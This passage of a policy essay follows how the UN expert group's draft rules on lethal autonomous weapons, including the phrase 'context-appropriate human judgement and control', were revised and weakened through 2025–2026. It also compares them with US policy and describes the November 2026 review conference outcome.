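Defenders of the word "appropriate" rightly say that no single rule suits both a ship under missile attack and a drone over a town. The word lets the standard vary with the danger and leaves the decision to commanders, who know the situation and are accountable for the result under the law of war.

Human Rights Watch objects that the directive does nothing to curb the spread of these weapons and considers it an inadequate response to the ethical and legal problems they raise. The directive also sets no minimum for what counts as "appropriate", so it does not prevent an official from deciding that ten seconds of thought about a day-long mission is appropriate.

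Courts often apply vague standards such as "reasonable care", but they publish their decisions, so people gradually learn what the standards require. The Pentagon's reviews could have clarified "appropriate" in the same way, but the Pentagon does not disclose them, so even a developer who wants to comply has little guidance, and the public has less. The NATO group's draft requirements are just as vague at first, but each project has to specify the details. The Pentagon could keep its flexible wording and still require every approval to record who decides, on what information, and for how long the weapon may continue attacking after that decision.

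Just Security makes a more modest proposal, which is to keep the framework and update its definitions. It argues that people use terms such as "autonomous" and "semi-autonomous" loosely, and that the line between them depends on what counts as a "specific target group". A weapon is semi-autonomous if an operator selects such a group, for example a particular formation of tanks. But if a commander sends a swarm of drones against a formation that an aircraft saw 20 minutes earlier, and the tanks scatter before the drones arrive, it is unclear whether the drones may search for them one by one.

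At 30 kilometres an hour, each tank could by then be anywhere within 10 kilometres, a circle of about 314 square kilometres. If the formation has ten tanks and the circle contains 30 other armoured vehicles, only a quarter of the vehicles the drones might find belong to the group the commander selected. The directive is stricter than the article suggests, because its definition of a specific group expressly excludes a general class of targets or a particular model of tank. But it has no rule for a group that was specific at launch and no longer is.

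The definitions matter because a weapon classed as semi-autonomous skips the senior review. They also need to cover AI agents that plan and carry out several steps of an operation, which the 2023 text does not clearly place in any category. The Washington Examiner's *Trump's AI mandate* argues that better definitions won't be enough and that engineers must build human control into the systems. The two proposals are compatible. Clearer definitions would settle which weapons senior officials have to review, but those officials would still need to know how much human judgment to require.

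## The United Nations draft text on autonomous weapons

British and American policies bind only British and American forces. For more than ten years, governments have discussed common rules in Geneva under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW), a treaty with 128 parties that restricts weapons such as landmines and blinding lasers. The parties decide by consensus, so any one of them can block a decision. They gave the drafting to a Group of Governmental Experts (GGE) on lethal autonomous weapons systems (LAWS). Its mandate for 2024 to 2026 was to formulate "a set of elements of an instrument" (reprinted in United Nations, 2025), meaning the possible contents of an agreement, without deciding whether it would be a treaty.

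The group's chair, the Dutch ambassador Robert in den Bosch, gave delegates a draft in 2024. Diplomats call it the rolling text because he kept revising it as the talks went on. Its central phrase is "context-appropriate human judgement and control". The American directive uses "judgment", campaigners use "control", and Britain uses "context-appropriate" to describe human involvement.

### How the phrase changed

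The phrase was strongest in the November 2024 draft, which included a ban on using autonomous weapons that operate without context-appropriate human control and judgement, according to Digital Watch's *GGE on lethal autonomous weapons systems*. Under that ban, a lack of human control would have been enough to make using a weapon unlawful.

The May 2025 draft included the phrase in the paragraphs on existing law. The United States objected to this placement because it does not think the law of war requires human control as such. According to Reaching Critical Will's *CCW Report, Vol. 13, No. 3*, Britain accepted the point but replied that people cannot comply with the law unless they can make informed judgments about these weapons and control their effects. Britain wanted the adjective because how people do this depends on the context. In December 2025 the chair moved the phrase to the part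 of the draft on obligations specific to autonomous weapons, according to Reaching Critical Will's *CCW Report, Vol. 14, No. 1*.

The December draft, *Rolling text* (GGE on LAWS, 2025), describes context-appropriate human judgement and control as "needed to ensure" that the use and effects of autonomous weapons comply with international law. It contains no separate ban on weapons that lack such control. A government could therefore argue that its weapon complied with the law in some other way.

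The experts adopted their final report, dated 4 September 2026. At a meeting a week later, delegates describing the result used the phrase "control and human judgment", which omits "context-appropriate" and applies "human" only to judgment. In the United Nations' *Seventh Review Conference of the High Contracting Parties*, a machine transcript of that meeting, Italy's delegate explains that people may exercise judgment and control "directly or indirectly". On that reading, a boundary that an engineer programs into a drone before launch could count as control, much as the philosopher Nathan Wood argues it should.

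### Limits on targets, time and area

The December draft is the most specific about what control involves. States "should" make sure the people responsible can adequately anticipate and control a weapon's effects, including by limiting the types of target, the duration, the area and the number of attacks it can make on its own. They should keep the weapon inside a defined perimeter and use it only against military objects. A responsible chain of command should operate it, and a person has to assess the legal obligations.

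The draft only recommends these measures and sets no figures, so a commander who lets a drone search 400 square kilometres for 24 hours has still limited its area and duration. The draft's test is whether anyone can anticipate the effects of a search on that scale. This is a better test than the American directive's because it does not depend only on what the commander intended.

Under the draft text's measure on the ability to intervene, states should ensure that people can deactivate a weapon in time "and/or" that the weapon can destroy, deactivate or neutralise itself. Because of the "or", a drone that destroys itself 30 minutes after jamming cuts its link satisfies this measure, even though nobody could have stopped it during those 30 minutes.

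The draft also covers the weapon's lifecycle. States should conduct legal reviews, test weapons in realistic simulations, train operators and commanders, and reduce both automation bias and bias in data sets. Under a later section, states must have effective ways to investigate and report incidents that may have broken the law of war.

The ICRC's *Working paper submitted to the CCW Group of Governmental Experts* (2026) points out that the May 2025 draft restricted autonomous weapons to "military objectives by nature", such as tanks, warships and military radars, which stay military regardless of how they are used. A civilian bus that carries soldiers in the morning may be a lawful target then, but it could be full of commuters by the time a weapon finds it. The chair removed the restriction from the draft of 5 June 2026, and the ICRC asked for it to be restored.

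The June draft became the substance of the draft report that the chair circulated in July. The following table compares it with the December draft and with the report that the experts adopted.

| Subject | December 2025 | June 2026 | Final report, September 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weapons whose effects people cannot anticipate and limit as the law requires | Use prohibited | Use prohibited | No such prohibition |
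| Attacks on people | Weapons should attack only military objects | No restriction to military objects, and no ban on targeting people | No ban on targeting people |
| Predictability, reliability, traceability and explainability | Not mentioned | Required | Not mentioned |
| Legal review of modified weapons | Recommended where the change has a significant impact | Included | Not included |
| Testing | Realistic simulations | Realistic and variable environments | Technical details left for later talks |

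The final report keeps some measures for exercising control. Limits on targets, time or area may have survived in some form, since France, Ireland, Mexico and Norway each listed what the report lacked and none mentioned those limits. The experts had also agreed on similar limits in 2023, according to Digital Watch's *GGE on lethal autonomous weapons systems adopts 2023 report* (2023), which makes their survival more plausible. But the ICRC told the later meeting that the report mostly restates general rules without turning them into specific guidance for the people who develop and use these weapons.

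The chair also deleted a paragraph from the December draft under which states would refrain from making, buying, stockpiling or transferring autonomous weapons that nobody could use lawfully. He explained the deletion on 3 September, in a session transcribed in the United Nations' *Group of Governmental Experts on Emerging Technologies* (2026). He said some governments rejected "shall" because it sounded like a treaty, while "should" risked weakening duties that states already had.

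### Predictable, reliable, traceable and explainable

Four requirements disappeared from the draft, returned and disappeared again. The campaign coalition Stop Killer Robots asked the chair to restore them to their original section, which indicates they were in the text before December 2025. The coalition argued that people cannot adequately understand a weapon's effects without these requirements, and that this understanding is a key component of meaningful human control. Brazil later told other governments that the December draft lacked such wording, which every earlier version had included.

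The chair restored the requirements in June 2026. In August, the ICRC urged governments to keep them, citing them as paragraph 39(c), and to keep the ban on weapons whose effects people cannot anticipate and limit. It argued that the two provisions together put into practice the existing ban on indiscriminate weapons and attacks.

Some delegations objected that the four words were not agreed terms in the law of war and had no shared meaning. On 3 September, the chair tried to save the paragraph by adding explanations of each concept. But the final report leaves them out, according to Human Rights Watch's *UN Talks on Killer Robots Ends with Calls for Negotiations Growing* (2026), which blames Russia, the United States and others for weakening widely supported provisions.

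The draft still requires that people *can* understand the use and anticipated effects of a weapon in different circumstances. The chair had changed this wording too, because he thought it was hard to ensure that anyone actually understands. His concern is reasonable, but providing a manual could meet the new standard even if nobody read it.

The four requirements matter most for systems that change with their own data. Take again the drone whose recognition model learned from an older model's labels, which marked trucks as rocket launchers. In the ordinary sense of the words:

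- **Predictability** lets a commander forecast what the drone will attack. Every retraining can make that forecast out of date.
- **Reliability** means that the drone identifies targets correctly often enough. Testers can establish this only if they have correct labels.
- **Traceability** lets investigators follow an attack back to the version of the model and the data behind it, where they could discover that software had written the labels.
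- **Explainability** helps people see which features the model relied on, such as the long flat bed of a truck.

These qualities would not be enough to stop the error from returning. A drone that attacks every flatbed truck is predictable once people know its habits. It will also appear reliable if testers score it against the old model's labels. Traceability would help the most, but someone would still have to compare the labels with independent evidence, which none of the four terms requires.

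### Weapons that learn and weapons that developers retrain

Under the December draft, states should ensure that the system cannot significantly modify its mission parameters without human intervention, "including through real-time machine learning". This would stop a deployed drone from teaching itself to search a larger area or to add bridges to its list of targets.

It is less clear whether the clause covers a change in how the drone recognises the targets already on its list. Suppose the mission is to attack rocket launchers within a certain square for two hours. If the model learns in flight to treat flatbed trucks as launchers, the drone will attack them, but its makers could claim that no parameter has changed because the area, the time and the listed type of target are all the same. Norway described a later version that would have required a person to authorise material changes to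 "mission and target parameters". That wording is better because the features that define a launcher are arguably target parameters.

That requirement did not reach the final report. Another United Nations transcript shows that on the afternoon of 4 September, hours before the adoption, Türkiye was still recording its interpretation of a paragraph on mission parameters. Under that interpretation, a weapon could act autonomously within parameters that a person had already authorised, for example to navigate or protect itself. The clause therefore seems to have been dropped in the last few hours. Austria complained that a few delegations had brought fundamental changes "at last minute".

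Retraining between missions came under a different part of the December draft, under which states should review any modification that has a significant impact on how a weapon identifies, selects and engages targets, or on its anticipated effects. This requirement is broader than the American directive's list of changes that require a new senior review, because it depends on what the change does rather than on whether engineers altered the algorithm.

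But "significant" leaves room for serious mistakes. Suppose an army tests an update on images of 10,000 vehicles, of which 100 are ambulances. If the new model classifies every ambulance as a military truck and everything else as before, only 1% of its answers have changed, so a developer who looked only at the total would consider a disastrous update minor. In September the chair replaced words such as "substantially" with "material" because he found them unhelpfully ambiguous, but "material" is also ambiguous unless someone decides which errors count.

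The final report omits reviews of modified weapons. The United States told the later meeting that the experts had needed more time to agree on when and how states should conduct these reviews. France also wants to return to the subject. Parties to the 1977 protocol to the Geneva Conventions still have to review new weapons.

None of these clauses deals with a system's outputs returning as its training data. The closest is the December draft's call for states to reduce "bias in data sets". A careful army could read that as a duty to find out who or what labelled its footage, but the draft does not state this. The European Union's rule on feedback loops is much more explicit, but it does not apply to weapons.

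### Who wants a treaty

By September 2026, 76 states supported moving to negotiations, according to Human Rights Watch. Seventy of them were parties to the convention, about 55% of its membership. At the meeting a week after the experts finished, Austria, Brazil, Ireland, Mexico, New Zealand, Norway and South Africa were among the states that asked for a mandate to negotiate. Most of these states disliked the gaps in the final report but thought it was enough to start negotiations. Norway argued that governments could settle the remaining disagreements during negotiations, and wanted to combine binding rules with practical guidelines.

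Russia sees no convincing reason for new restrictions. It told the meeting that existing law fully applies to weapons with AI and that autonomous weapons can help armies comply with it. Russia accepts that human control is important but wants each state to decide what form it takes.

The first part of this argument has some force, because the law of war already forbids indiscriminate attacks, and such attacks remained illegal after the experts deleted a paragraph about them. The second part is much weaker. If every government chooses its own form of control and nobody else can examine the choice, the term "human control" rules out as little as it did in Britain in 2013.

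The United States also opposes a new treaty, but it engaged more with the details. It praised the final report's characterisation of autonomous weapons and its paragraphs on control and human judgment. It asked for several more years of work, smaller groups on legal and technical questions, and voluntary exchanges about how states apply the law. During drafting, it insisted that the text accurately distinguish existing legal duties from new proposals, since governments belong to different treaties.

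Other governments were cautious for different reasons. India wants rules that do not stigmatise new technology or impede legitimate research. Türkiye joined the consensus on the understanding that "control and human judgment" creates no new legal standard and does not mean constant direct control. Singapore made the best practical objection, which was that a binding agreement would hardly be effective if the states with the most advanced weapons stayed out. Supporters could answer that a treaty would at least bind its members and give other governments a standard to cite, but it would not restrict Russia's use of drones if Russia never joined.

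The ICRC wants a treaty that goes further than the draft and bans autonomous weapons that target people. It finds it hard to imagine a realistic battle in which such a weapon would not pose a significant risk to civilians or to wounded or surrendering soldiers. It also worries that police forces and armed groups would acquire these weapons. At the September meeting, its delegate called the experts' old mandate "finished, concluded, finalised and done" in response to the idea of renewing it.

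### What depends on the choice of words

Campaign groups prefer "meaningful human control" because it suggests a minimum level of control. Suppose an army expects jamming and sends a drone to search a town overnight with no link to its operator. The army could argue that limits set before launch are the only form of control "appropriate" to that context. To call the control meaningful, it would have to show that those limits gave people real influence over what happened in the town. During the September talks, two groups organised an event on what they called "the Retreat from 'Meaningful'" (UNODA, 2026).

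The two adjectives differ less than this dispute suggests, since neither is defined. Governments could attach the same limits on targets, time and area to either. British policy uses both. The ICRC, which also calls for meaningful human control, was willing to accept the June draft as a basis for negotiations because the draft included detailed measures and requirements.

A prohibition would constrain an army more than a recommendation would, even if the recommendation used a stronger adjective to describe human control. The 2024 wording prohibited using a weapon without human control. The December 2025 draft said that control was "needed" to comply with other rules, and it listed specific measures that states "should" take.

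The final report's definition of the weapons is also fairly strict. The chair put on record that it depends on what a system "is capable of" doing, not on the purpose it was designed for. A drone that could attack by itself but normally waits for an operator might therefore fall under the international definition and still avoid the American senior review, which depends on the weapon's intended use.

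The chair also explained that people choose a "specific group of targets" only if those planning or carrying out the attack have identified the group themselves, for example as a particular formation. If they choose only a class, such as tanks, and the weapon selects which ones to attack, the weapon counts as autonomous.

Neither phrase would bring targeting software under the agreement. The December draft covers weapons that can "identify, select, and engage a target" without human intervention in those tasks. Patriot in automatic mode fits that description, as do Ukrainian drones that find and attack targets by themselves. Lavender and Maven do not fit it, because people order the strikes. The measures on automation bias and data sets would have been useful in Gaza and Minab, but they apply only to autonomous weapons.

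### The review conference of November 2026

The convention's parties met in Geneva on 16 November for their seventh review conference, which was to decide what to do with the experts' report. Late in 2025, 156 states had backed a General Assembly resolution that called for the experts to complete their work "with a view to future negotiation", according to Stop Killer Robots (2025). During the conference, the coalition counted 98 states that supported a binding instrument or were open to negotiating one. The September count of 76 used a stricter test, so the difference between the two counts does not measure growth in support.

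The conference finished on Saturday 21 November, a day late. Jurist, a legal news service, reports that opposition from major military powers, including Russia and the United States, prevented a mandate to negotiate a binding treaty. The parties instead told the experts to draft an international instrument in 2027 and 2028. They put off choosing between a binding protocol and a non-binding framework until the experts have finished the draft and recommended one.

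The experts, who only formulated elements of an instrument under the old mandate, now have to produce the instrument itself. Switzerland, whose ambassador presided, called the compromise a "significant step forward". The ICRC regretted that the conference had not agreed to a clear and immediate mandate for binding rules, and Stop Killer Robots criticised the decision for delaying a ban on autonomous weapons that attack people.

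Leaving the legal form open may make agreement on the contents easier, because governments that oppose a treaty can take part without committing themselves to one. It also gives them a reason to resist specific wording, in case the text later becomes binding. At the September talks, for example, some delegations objected to "shall" even though the experts had no mandate to write a treaty.

Consensus will still apply in 2028, so Russia or the United States could again prevent a binding protocol. Panama has suggested looking at Article 8 of the convention, under which a majority of the parties can require a conference on a new protocol. The 70 parties that supported negotiations in September would be enough. Any resulting protocol would bind only the states that joined it.
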